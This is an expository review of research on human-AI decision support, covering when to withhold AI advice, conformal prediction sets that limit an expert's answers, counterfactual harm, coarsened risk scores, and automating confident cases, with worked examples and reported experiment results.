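To solve this, a trial would have to randomise whole policies, for example by giving some judges the new policy for several months and comparing them with judges who kept the old one. Randomising more individual cases would still measure how people respond to advice that appears at random.

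### Simulated users

With simulated users, a designer can calculate the decision both with and without advice for every case. The designer can then check whether an estimator finds the true gain, which is impossible with logs of human decisions.

Simulations can mislead because simulated people behave as the designer assumes. In Giacchetta and colleagues' artificial data, each case has 20 features. The simulated person without advice is a statistical model trained on nine of them, and the person with advice is a model trained on all 20. The second model learns from data how much weight to give the extra features, so it doesn't represent someone who trusts advice too much or is distracted by it. The policy matched the accuracy of constant advice while showing advice on 30% of cases when there were two possible answers and 50% when there were four. But in the real email data, constant advice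 lowered accuracy, which a designer could not have foreseen from the simulation.

Simulations based on real error rates can mislead too. Modiste outperformed constant advice for simulated users who needed different support on different topics, but not for real participants answering questions. The simulation included only users with such varied needs, and it left out people's ability to notice for themselves when the model was unreliable.

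Simulated users are more useful for finding what would make a policy fail. A designer could make these users take advice less seriously as it becomes rarer, or let them ask for it on hard cases without recording why. If a small effect of this kind eliminates the estimated gain, the designer should measure that effect in real people before relying on the log.

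## Prediction sets that limit which answers an expert may give

Even well-chosen advice doesn't help if the person rejects it, and the policies described so far all let the person decide whether to accept it. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) remove that decision in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*. Their system narrows the possible answers to a short list, called the prediction set, and the expert must choose from it. A doctor who would otherwise consider 16 diagnoses might see three. The doctor then picks the one that fits the patient best, without having to decide how far to trust the AI.

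Straitouri and colleagues compare this restriction to aircraft systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions in normal flight. They accept that experts may need to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances. If the right answer isn't in the prediction set, the expert is certain to be wrong, so the design depends on controlling how often this happens.

### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It needs calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used to train the classifier.

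Suppose a classifier identifies animals in photographs, and the designer has nine calibration photographs. The classifier gave their right labels these probabilities:

95%, 92%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 40%, 35%, 15%.

For a coverage of 80%, the designer does the following:

1. Subtract each probability from 1 to get a score. The scores run from 0.05 to 0.85, and a high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
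2. Add one to the number of calibration cases, multiply by the coverage and round up. Here, 10 × 0.8 = 8.
3. Take the eighth-smallest score, 0.65, as the threshold.
4. For each new photograph, list every label with a score of 0.65 or less, which means a probability of at least 35%.

Now suppose the classifier gives a new photograph a 42% chance of being a dog, 36% a cat and 16% a bear, with the remaining 6% spread over other animals. The list depends on the coverage:

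| Coverage | Lowest probability listed | List |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | Empty |
| 70% | 40% | Dog |
| 80% | 35% | Dog, cat |
| 90% | 15% | Dog, cat, bear |

When the list is empty, the system can let the expert choose from all the labels.

The method works because the score of the new photograph's right label is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth when ranked with the nine calibration scores. In eight of those ten positions, the score is at or below the threshold. This is true however bad the classifier is, although a bad classifier produces longer lists. The method requires the new photographs to come from the same source as the calibration photographs.

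The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. The true coverage typically differs from the target by about 12 percentage points with nine calibration photographs, and by about 4 points with 120.

### How long the list should be

When experts must choose from the list, their accuracy is the chance that the list contains the right answer multiplied by the chance that they pick it when it does. A shorter list lowers the first number and usually raises the second. The figures might look like this:

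| Labels listed | List contains the right one | Expert picks it if listed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 100% | 76% | 76% |
| About 4 | 99% | 86% | 85% |
| About 2 | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| 1 | 85% | 100% | 85% |

The expert works alone in the first row, and the AI decides alone in the last row. If the best lists always contained either one label or all of them, the design would be equivalent to learning to defer. It can do better than learning to defer when the AI is good at ruling out most labels and the expert is good at choosing among the rest.

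### Finding the best threshold

*m* calibration cases give only *m* different thresholds, so the task is to estimate how accurate experts would be with each. Straitouri and colleagues first did this with a model based on the mistakes experts make when they work alone. It assumes that removing some options doesn't change how the expert weighs the others. Suppose an expert who sees a dog says "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 25%, "bear" 10% and something else 5%. If the list contains only dog and cat, the predicted chance of a right answer is 60 / (60 + 25), or 71%. If it contains only dog and bear, the chance is 86%.

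Real experts may not behave like this. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) therefore uses a bandit algorithm, which learns from experts' actual choices. For each case, the bandit picks a threshold, shows the resulting list and records whether the expert chose correctly.

An ordinary bandit would have to try every threshold separately. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez avoid this by assuming monotonicity, which means that an expert who picks the right answer from a list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. It follows that an expert who misses the right answer on a list that contains it would also have missed it on any longer list.

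Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the list is "dog, cat". If the expert says "cat", the bandit learns that this list works and that "dog" alone would have failed, but it learns nothing about "dog, cat, bear". If the expert says "dog", the bandit learns that all three lists fail. "Dog" alone would have failed because it leaves out the cat, and "dog, cat, bear" would have failed by monotonicity.

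The algorithm always tests the middle threshold among those it has no information about yet, so each answer gives it some information about at least half of them. It needs about 7 cases to get some information about all 120 thresholds, while an ordinary bandit algorithm needs 120.

Nobody can see the same case afresh with two different lists, so researchers can't check monotonicity for an individual decision. They can check whether people, on average, pick the right answer more often from shorter lists that contain it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that they did, except on easy photographs, where people were nearly always right anyway. The method also tolerated violations of monotonicity. When the researchers scrambled the recorded results for every photograph, their best bandit still found a threshold with accuracy only 3.8% below the best possible.

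Like Modiste, this bandit needs the right answer to each case. A designer could run it on cases with known answers before putting the system into use.

### When the likeliest answers make a bad list

Conformal prediction always lists the labels that the classifier considers most likely. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can be a mistake. In its example, the right answer is A with probability 40%, B with 35% and C with 25%. An expert working alone guesses at random when the answer is A. When the answer is B or C, the expert gets it right 60% of the time and says A the other 40%.

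| List | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| A, B | 41% |
| A, B, C | 49% |
| B, C | 60% |

The expert never confuses B with C, so removing A from the list makes them right whenever the answer is B or C. It also makes them wrong whenever the answer is A, but they would have got only a third of those cases right with A on the list. Conformal prediction can't produce this list, because it never lists B and C without A. An expert might reasonably object to a list that omits the most likely answer, and the benefit disappears if the model of the expert's mistakes is wrong.

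De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Guaranteeing a list reasonably close to the best is also hard. With 16 labels, a computer can check all 65,535 possible lists, but with 50 labels there are about a thousand trillion.

The practical alternative is a greedy algorithm. It considers the most likely label, then the two most likely, then the three most likely, and so on. Within each group, it builds a list by repeatedly adding the label that gives the expert the highest predicted accuracy, and it keeps the best list found overall. It also checks every list that conformal prediction could produce, so its choice never has lower predicted accuracy than conformal prediction's.

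De Toni and colleagues tested the algorithm on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels, using a simulated expert based on real people's mistakes:

| Noise | Expert alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal lists | Greedy lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Second-lowest | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Second-highest | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| Highest | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

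Most of the improvement comes from narrowing the options at all, and the greedy algorithm adds at most 1.4 points. It helped more on artificial data when a weak expert (45% accurate) worked with a strong classifier (90%). The expert reached at most 89.6% accuracy with conformal lists, no better than the classifier alone, and 93.6% with greedy lists. But the simulated expert followed exactly the model that the algorithm uses to predict mistakes, so the advantage could be smaller with real people.

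The greedy lists worked by separating labels that the expert confuses. In one test, they were two to three times less likely than conformal lists to contain both the right label and the one the expert most often mistook for it, even though they were longer overall. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) instead use people's confusions to choose between several experts. If the classifier's list contains more than one label, the system gives the case to the expert best at telling those labels apart.

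### Strict lists and lenient lists

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested whether people should be allowed to choose answers outside the list. They recruited 2,751 people online, who made 194,407 predictions about 1,200 noisy photographs. With a strict list, participants had to choose one of its labels, while with a lenient one they could also choose "Other" and then pick any remaining label. The study covered every list that conformal prediction could produce for each photograph, so the researchers could compare all the thresholds directly.

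People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8%. Strict lists led to higher accuracy than lenient ones at all thresholds that worked well. At very low coverage, the two designs led to similar accuracy because many of the lists were empty, and participants then chose from all 16 labels under either design.

The result is surprising at first, since a lenient list allows every answer that a strict one does. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain it by pointing out that people with a lenient list gave a wrong answer when the right one was listed more often than they found a right answer that was missing from the list. But this comparison doesn't fully explain the result, because some of those wrong answers were on the list, and people could have given them with a strict list too. Leniency lowers accuracy only when people answer from outside a list from which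 they would have chosen correctly.

Suppose the list contains the right label for 950 photographs out of 1,000. Letting people answer outside the list can then correct at most 50 answers. If people get 15 of those right but wrongly abandon the list in 40 of the other 950 cases, they end up with 25 fewer right answers than if they had been restricted to the list. The classifier also tends to leave out the right label when a photograph is unclear, so people may struggle to recognise it too.

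The balance could be different for real experts. The participants saw only the photograph, whereas a doctor who has talked to the patient may know that none of the listed diagnoses can be right. If experts recovered 40 of the 50 answers and wrongly abandoned the list only 10 times, letting them answer outside it would add 30 right answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with doctors and other specialists but point out that these are expensive, and their own study cost £7,150 without any specialists.

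Some evidence suggests that lists can also help as ordinary advice. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study of medical experts labelling clinical notes, in which suggesting several options appeared to improve accuracy more than suggesting one. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment on accuracy and speed. It compared conformal lists with another type of list that contained the right answer equally often, so coverage could not explain a difference between them.

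Google has developed a tool that suggests possible skin conditions from photographs and the patient's history. Physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases, according to a study cited in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024). The study doesn't show whether limiting them to the tool's suggestions would have helped more.

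### Counterfactual harm

A strict list sometimes excludes the correct answer, and an expert who would have been right alone then gets it wrong. Straitouri and colleagues call this counterfactual harm. It can happen even when average accuracy rises. For example, accuracy would rise from 76% to 88% if the lists corrected 15 wrong answers in every 100 and made 3 correct ones wrong.

This harm is easy to measure under monotonicity, which means that an expert who can find the right answer among all the labels can also find it on a shorter list that contains it. The list then causes harm only when it omits the right answer and the expert would have been right alone. A designer can count these cases in records of unaided decisions, without showing anyone a list.

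If monotonicity holds only on average, which is the version that researchers can test, the records give a range. Suppose there are 100 past decisions:

| | Right answer listed | Right answer missing |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right alone | 73 | 3 |
| Expert wrong alone | 20 | 4 |

The harm is at least 3% and at most 23%. On the 93 cases with the right answer listed, experts alone made 20 errors, and average monotonicity implies that they would make no more than 20 with the list. But the errors could fall on different cases. If all 20 fell on cases that the experts would have got right alone, they would add 20 percentage points to the 3%.

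To keep the harm below a limit, the designer counts the harmful cases *H* among *n* calibration cases and accepts a threshold only if

(*H* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit.

With 120 calibration cases, a limit of 5% allows 5 harmful cases, and a limit of 1% allows none. More calibration cases make the rule less conservative.

This guarantee relies on the stronger form of monotonicity. With the weaker form, the designer has to limit the whole 23%, which is much harder. The range is wider because of the 20 cases in which the expert is wrong without the list and the right answer is on it. A list can help only in such cases, so a tight limit would rule out most useful lists.

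Straitouri and colleagues tested five classifiers on photographs that 145 people had already labelled without help, and also used the decisions from the large study of strict lists. Every threshold that removed options caused some harm. The thresholds that gave the highest accuracy did not meet a 1% limit on harm, so staying within the limit required longer lists and led to fewer right answers overall. The same trade-off appeared with all five classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 69% to 85%.

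A limit on average harm doesn't protect everyone equally. If the harm is 1% for nine-tenths of patients and 11% for the rest, the average is 2%. Straitouri and colleagues warn that such differences could arise between demographic groups, but leave measuring and preventing them to future work. Their definition of harm also treats all errors as equally harmful, although missing a cancer is much worse than mistaking one rash for another.

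### Lists that the person and the AI build together

A list is less likely to exclude the expert's answer if the expert helps to write it. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) have the person propose some possible answers, and the AI then removes some and adds others. Of the cases where the person listed the right answer, the AI may remove it in at most a share ε. Of the cases where the person missed it, the AI must add it in at least a share 1 − δ.

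Noorani and colleagues prove that the shortest lists that satisfy both limits use two thresholds, one for labels the person proposed and one for all others. Suppose the AI keeps a proposed label if its probability is at least 5% and adds a new one if its probability is at least 30%. For the earlier photograph, a person who proposed "dog, wolf" would get back "dog, cat" if the AI gave "wolf" a probability below 5%.

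The designer uses conformal prediction to set both thresholds, the first from calibration cases where the person listed the right answer and the second from those where the person missed it.

The table shows how often each type of list contained the right answer, followed by its average length. The AI-only lists were conformal sets with about the same coverage as the joint lists.

| Task | Person's list | AI's list | Joint list |
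|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy photographs | 80%, 2.00 labels | 91%, 1.65 labels | 90%, 1.49 labels |
| Diagnoses, with GPT-5 | 87%, 1.95 labels | 93%, 1.95 labels | 93%, 1.65 labels |
| Diagnoses, with GPT-4o | 87%, 1.95 labels | 90%, 9.12 labels | 93%, 3.14 labels |

With the weaker language model, GPT-4o, the joint lists were longer than the person's but far shorter than the model's. However, no one worked with the AI in these tests. The "person's" lists for the photographs combined several people's earlier answers, and those for the diagnoses came from a rule-based system. The tests also measured only what was on the final list, not what anyone would have chosen from it.

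People might also change what they propose once they know how the AI responds. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, deal with this by adjusting the thresholds after every case. In this version, the person and the AI can exchange lists and messages several times before the person decides. The threshold τ that protects the person's right answers changes by

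η(*E* − ε),

where *E* is 1 if the AI left out a right answer that the person had listed and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the step. A higher τ makes the AI keep more labels. If ε is 0.05 and η is 0.1, each error raises τ by 0.095, and each case without an error lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 cases without an error to cancel one error, which corresponds to an error rate of 5%. The method guarantees that the average error rate can't exceed the target by more than (1 + η) / (η*T*) after *T* cases. Here that is about 1 percentage point after 1,000 cases, however people behave. But the system must learn the right answer after each case, and the guarantee covers only the AI's lists, not people's decisions.

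Noorani and colleagues tested how the lists affected decisions by recruiting 50 people for 1,000 rounds of a counting task. Participants saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed the number of triangles, squares or stars in it by giving three consecutive numbers. They then saw the AI's list, looked at the image again for half a second and could revise their guess. The AI then showed a final list, and participants gave their final answer. They could ignore the lists.

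The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the AI. People abandoned right answers more often when the AI's target rate for leaving out their right answers was 30% instead of 5%. They recovered more of the right answers they had missed when the AI had a stricter target for supplying those answers. The size of these effects is uncertain because each version had only about 17 participants.

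In one version, people who started with the right number in their range dropped it 35.3% of the time when the AI left it out and 5.1% of the time when the AI included it. In another version, people who started without the right number added it 35.8% of the time when the AI listed it and 6.4% of the time when it didn't. Some of these differences may be due to the images, because an image that confuses the AI may also leave people less sure. Still, the results suggest that leaving an answer off a list can mislead people even when they are free to choose it.

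### What coverage leaves out

Coverage is how often a prediction set contains the right answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set doesn't show which of its members are more credible. The set "dog, cat" looks the same whether the classifier assigns the two about equal probability or assigns the dog a much higher one. With reliable probabilities, it is fairly easy to work out what a rational person should do, but a set with a known coverage doesn't provide enough information to settle this. De Toni and colleagues also found that coverage can be a poor guide to how accurate people will be when they choose from the set.

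Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, focus on the cost of rare mistakes. If a list has 95% coverage, anything could happen in the other 5% of cases. They calculate the worst expected loss from an action as

*L*ᵢₙ + α max(0, *L*ₒᵤₜ − *L*ᵢₙ),

where α is the chance that the right answer is missing from the list, *L*ᵢₙ is the worst loss if the right answer is listed, and *L*ₒᵤₜ is the worst loss if it isn't.

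Suppose a list contains only a cold and flu, and α is 0.05. The doctor can send the patient home or order a test for meningitis:

| Action | Worst loss if the answer is listed | Worst loss if it isn't | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 1 | 100 | 5.95 |
| Order the test | 3 | 5 | 3.10 |

A doctor who considered only the listed conditions would send the patient home. Accounting for the 5% makes the test the better choice. Wang and Dobriban also design lists that minimise this kind of loss while keeping the required coverage. In their experiments, which included medical diagnosis, their method led to fewer critical mistakes than methods that consider only the listed outcomes.

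This is a problem particularly for strict lists. If the doctor had to choose one of the listed diagnoses and treat the patient accordingly, nobody would order the test. If the list were only information, the doctor could still guard against a diagnosis it leaves out.

### Narrowing choices over a series of decisions

In many jobs, each decision affects the next. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested strict lists in a game about containing a wildfire. At each step, the player picks one of the burning tiles on a map. An AI agent scores these tiles, and the system fades out those the player may not pick.

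The agent scores each choice from 0 to 1. The system always allows the highest-scoring choice. It adds a small random boost to the other scores, then also allows any choice whose boosted score is within ε of the highest. The player can choose any burning tile if ε is 1, but only the highest-scoring one if ε is 0 and the boost is tiny.

The random boost makes the lists change gradually as ε changes. Without it, a tiny change in ε could remove a choice in many games at once. Because the average result also changes gradually, a bandit algorithm can search for the best ε efficiently. It tests the middle of each interval of values, drops the intervals that do clearly worse than the best one, and splits each remaining interval in half to test again.

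In the experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 games. Players with the narrowed choices did about 30% better than players on their own and just over 2% better than the AI agent. This is complementarity, but most of the gain comes from the agent, which would score about 127 alone if people scored 100 alone and about 130 with the system. A system that worked this well would let a person do slightly better than the agent in settings where the law or good sense requires a person to make each decision. In other settings, the extra 2% has to justify the person's time.

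## Showing a coarser signal or automating the case instead

A system that withholds advice on a case also withholds the AI's information about it. Economists have studied when this loss is worth accepting and whether a vaguer message or full automation would work better.

### When overruling the algorithm feels risky

One argument for withholding a recommendation is that it can change what people want as well as what they believe. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who is reluctant to overrule an algorithm. If the judge releases someone the algorithm recommended jailing, and that person commits a crime, the judge may face an audit or public anger. People may also feel a loss more keenly when they compare it with the result of following the recommendation.

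Let *c* be the cost of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and *k* the cost of releasing someone who commits a crime. Without a recommendation, the judge should release a defendant if the chance of a crime is at most

*c* / (*c* + *k*).

If releasing someone against a recommendation to jail carries an extra personal cost Δ when it goes wrong, the judge's threshold falls to

*c* / (*c* + *k* + Δ).

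When all three costs are equal, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%. The judge then jails a defendant with a 40% risk, even if what the defendant said in court had convinced the judge that release was right. A similar penalty for jailing someone against a recommendation to release raises the threshold to 67%.

The penalty is most harmful in borderline cases. If the algorithm puts the risk at 95%, the judge will rarely know enough to justify release, so the pressure to agree changes few decisions. If it puts the risk at 51%, the recommendation adds little information, but the pressure can lead the judge to disregard what they know. Withholding the recommendation therefore helps most when the algorithm is least certain.

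In an example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the judge and the algorithm each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant commits a crime if the numbers add up to at least 1. With equal costs, the error rates work out as follows:

| What the algorithm can do | Errors without the penalty | Errors with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Recommend jail or release, each half the time | 12.5% | 13.9% |
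| Recommend jail, recommend release or stay silent, each a third of the time | 8.3% | 9.0% |

Allowing silence reduces errors by 4.9 points with the penalty and 4.2 points without it. Most of the improvement occurs without the penalty because a judge who knows the rule can infer from silence that the case is borderline. A "borderline" message would work just as well if it created no pressure. If the judge could see the algorithm's number, there would be no errors, so in this example silence is an improvement only over a bare recommendation.

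McLaughlin and Spiess argue that withholding advice can also help when the algorithm produces a risk score, because people may treat a high score as a recommendation. How much it helps depends on the size of the penalty, which a court would have to measure.

### Replacing a score with categories

Calibrated coarsening gives advice on every case but makes it less precise. It replaces a continuous score with a few categories and sets the boundaries between them to improve decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong propose it in *Calibrated Coarsening* (2025) for people who give a score too much or too little weight.

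Suppose an AI gives each loan applicant a score equal to their true chance of repaying, and the scores are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If both kinds of error matter equally, a loan specialist should approve anyone above 50%. But a specialist who has a poor impression of the applicants might insist on 70% or even 80%. If specialists treat a category as equivalent to the average score within it, their accuracy is as follows:

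| Score the specialist insists on | Full score shown | "Above 50" or "below 50" | "Above 60" or "below 60" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71% | 75% | 74% |
| 80% | 66% | 50% | 74% |

The specialist who insists on 70% wrongly rejects applicants who score between 50% and 70%. The message "above 50" groups these applicants with stronger ones, and since the group averages 75%, the specialist approves them all. The specialist who insists on 80% rejects everyone because that average is too low, and does much worse than with the full score. A threshold of 60 raises the average to 80%, which is just enough for this specialist to approve the group.

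To find the best single threshold *t*, suppose a share *A* of specialists follow the message. Let *f*(*t*) be the density of applicants with a score of *t*, and *v*(*t*) the expected benefit of approving one of them. Raising the threshold slightly makes the followers reject these applicants, so the total benefit changes at the rate

−*A* *f*(*t*) *v*(*t*).

The best threshold is the probability of repayment at which approving an applicant brings neither a gain nor a loss on average. If a repaid loan earns *b* and a default costs *c*, this threshold is *c* / (*b* + *c*), the same as Horvitz's threshold for interruptions. It is 50% when the two amounts are equal, and 80% when a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns.

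The calculation assumes that moving the threshold doesn't change who follows the message, and that the followers' own impressions of applicants are typical. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the result is approximately right when these assumptions nearly hold. They also prove that if the designer knew a biased specialist's own impression of an applicant, some single threshold would always do better than showing the full score.

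### The loan experiment

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the method on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist assessed 50 real applications from customers of the lender Home Credit, using facts such as income, time in their current job and credit scores. They earned a 10-cent bonus for approving a loan that the customer had repaid on time or rejecting one that the customer had not. The AI had learned from about 300,000 past applicants and used everything the specialists could see.

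Each specialist worked through five blocks of ten applications, in random order, with a different form of help in each.

| Form of help | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| Full score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

The theory had predicted that 50 would be about the best threshold. Accuracy at that threshold was 4 points higher than with the full score and 6 points higher than with no help. The advantage over the full score shrinks to about 3 points after adjusting for differences between applications, but remains statistically significant. Specialists also decided about 7% faster at that threshold than with the full score. The other two thresholds did no better than the full score, so simplifying the advice was not enough by itself.

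The specialists gave their own impressions too much weight. Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time, barely worse than the specialists did alone, and following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. The threshold of 50 helped mainly by getting the specialists to approve creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have rejected.

Dreyfuss and Hoong also used each specialist's decisions to predict which threshold would suit them best. They estimate that 55% should keep the threshold of 50, 30% should switch to a threshold of 70, and 15% should switch to a threshold of 30, which would raise average accuracy by another 2.5 points. They simulated this gain using only ten decisions per person with each form of help. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment with loan officers to test personalised thresholds.

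### Predicting the effect of any policy from one curve

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give different advice. They consider yes-or-no questions and let the AI decide some cases alone. Their method requires one curve, *V*(*x*), which is how often people answer correctly when an AI tells them the probability of "yes" is *x*. They call the curve a sufficient statistic because, under their main assumption, a designer can find the best policy without knowing anything else about how people behave.

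The assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. A message of "70%" must therefore have the same effect whether the AI's estimate is 70% in every case or 50% in half the cases and 90% in the other half. If this holds, we can use the curve to answer two questions.

The AI should decide a case alone if it would be right more often than a person who sees its estimate, which means that

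max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*).

For the remaining cases, the designer has to choose between showing exact estimates and grouping them. Suppose the AI gives 42 statements a 24% chance of being true and another 58 an 81% chance. According to the curve that Agarwal and colleagues measured, people who saw these figures would classify about 76 of the 100 statements correctly. If they saw only the average, 57%, they would get about 64 right. Whenever the curve is convex (bends upwards like a bowl), grouping estimates can't help. Withholding the estimate can't help either, since it amounts to putting every case in one group.

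### The fact-checking experiment

To measure the curve, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web. They also saw probabilities from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, which could not search the web. The curve was approximately convex. People did worse than the AI when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and better when it was in between. When the AI's estimate was 50%, for example, people were right 62% of the time.

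The best policy was therefore to automate the confident cases and show people the AI's full estimate on the rest. The researchers tested this and four other policies on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the estimate on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, show no estimate on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
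| People decide every case with the full estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case with one of three estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case with no estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Automating the confident cases raised accuracy by 2.6 points over showing the estimate every time. Showing people the estimate on the remaining cases added 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and took them longer: about 20 seconds per statement compared with 16, counting automated statements as zero.

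When people had to decide every case, showing three levels of advice worked as well as showing the full estimate. The prediction for people who saw no estimate was too low, probably because statements the AI was sure about were also easier for people. This violates the assumption behind the curve, but the error was small and didn't change which policy was best.

### Under-response and reduced effort

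People did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they overrated their own findings. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, when people saw all of the AI's estimates, weighing all the evidence correctly would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting overconfidence alone would have added 1.7 points, and correcting distrust of the AI only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists instead found too little trust in the AI and no overconfidence.

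Seeing the AI's estimate also made people try less hard. They spent about 8% less time per statement than people who didn't see it, and the reduction was larger when the AI was confident. But this had little effect on the quality of what they found, except on statements the AI rated as probably false.

If the effect had been larger, the curve might not have been convex, and withholding some estimates could have helped. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a more precise AI reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40% and made their decisions less accurate.

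### Why the recommendations differ

| | McLaughlin and Spiess | Dreyfuss and Hoong | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the AI decide alone? | No | No | Yes |
| How do people use its advice? | They follow it too much | They follow it too little | They follow it too little |
| What do they know that the AI doesn't? | What they learn in court | Nothing | What they find online |
| Best design | Silence on uncertain cases | Two categories | Automation of confident cases, full estimates on the rest |

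Coarsening is useful in lending only because a person has to decide. Lenders are legally liable for their decisions and may have to defend them against claims of discrimination, which is partly why they keep people involved. If the AI could decide alone, it would be right 82% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than specialists who saw the best message. Similarly, if the law required people to check every fact, the best policy in the fact-checking experiment would be to show the full estimate every time.

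Whether silence helps depends on which way people err. It helps a judge who fears overruling the algorithm, because it removes the pressure to agree. The loan specialists and fact-checkers already relied too much on their own judgement, and silence would have left them with nothing else. Coarsening the signal gave the AI's weaker signals more influence by grouping them with stronger ones. For a judge who is afraid to disagree, a clear category could make matters worse by looking more like an instruction.

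Private knowledge explains much of the apparent conflict between the two experiments. The loan specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't, so they were more accurate when they agreed with it more often. When Agarwal and colleagues recalculated their best policy to maximize agreement, the result was also a two-category message, with a boundary at about 52%. But fact-checkers could sometimes find evidence that the AI lacked, and a message designed to make them agree with the AI would have wasted that evidence.

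Dreyfuss and Hoong also point out that the single-curve method can fail when people and the AI rely on the same information, as in their own experiment. Suppose a person knows everything the AI knows. If the AI's estimate is 50% in every case, the person can only guess. If it is 0% in half the cases and 100% in the others, the person will always be right. Yet a system that shows only the average estimate would display "50%" in both situations.

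The fact-checking result doesn't rule out every kind of withholding advice. The curve averages over all statements with the same estimate, and the AI may mislead people on some of them. A policy that also uses the content of the case, as Giacchetta and colleagues' did with emails, might identify those statements.

### How much automation could add

Stronger AI makes automation more attractive. Agarwal and colleagues combined their 2024 curve with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading mid-2026 model with web search. The model alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. If people made every decision after seeing its estimates, predicted accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but it would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the model alone.

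Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a larger benefit from automation on visual puzzles. Twenty people who saw an AI's probabilities for each possible answer were right 60.5% of the time. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had automatically replaced the person's whenever the AI strongly preferred one option. The replacements would have introduced some of the AI's mistakes but corrected far more cases where people had rejected a right answer. The researchers applied this rule to answers already collected, so they didn't test how people would behave if they knew the AI could overrule them.

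## How people respond to advice that comes only sometimes

An advising policy can change the behaviour it predicts, because people may react differently once advice comes only sometimes. Suppose that on one kind of case, people made errors 10% of the time without advice and 12% with it, so the policy withholds advice. If users take the lack of advice as a sign that the case is easy and stop checking their work, their error rate may rise to 15%, which is worse than if they had been shown the advice.

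### Rare advice

In Noti and Chen's pretrial experiment, participants in the learned arm may have copied the advice so often because it was rare, better targeted or more forcefully worded. The random arm had neither the better targeting nor the more forceful wording, but how often its participants saw advice varied. Those who saw it less often tended to accept it more often (correlation −0.23) and move their estimates further towards it (−0.29).

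These relationships are modest. Differences in how much advice people saw account for about 5% of the variation in acceptance and 8% of the variation in influence. Several causes could explain them. People who see less advice may value it more because it is rare, be less tired of weighing it, or have had fewer chances to see it look wrong. People might also follow the first few recommendations closely and then lose interest. Someone who saw 5 recommendations would then have a higher average than someone who saw 20, even if both reacted identically to the first 5.

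### People who see themselves as experts

A better test is to give different groups different amounts of advice and then compare how they respond to the same recommendations. Wolczynski and colleagues did this in a preregistered experiment published in October 2026. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the responses of the 455 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest a retirement fund. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they had been right.

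Every question had two good options and two or three poor ones, so the AI could contradict a good answer without giving bad advice. One group of 213 people received advice on all eight questions. The other 242 read at the start that the AI would advise them only when its advice would be highly valuable. On two randomly chosen questions from 3 to 6, this second group saw only the message "No advice available." On the last two questions, everyone received a good recommendation that differed from their own answer, and the researchers measured how often people switched to it.

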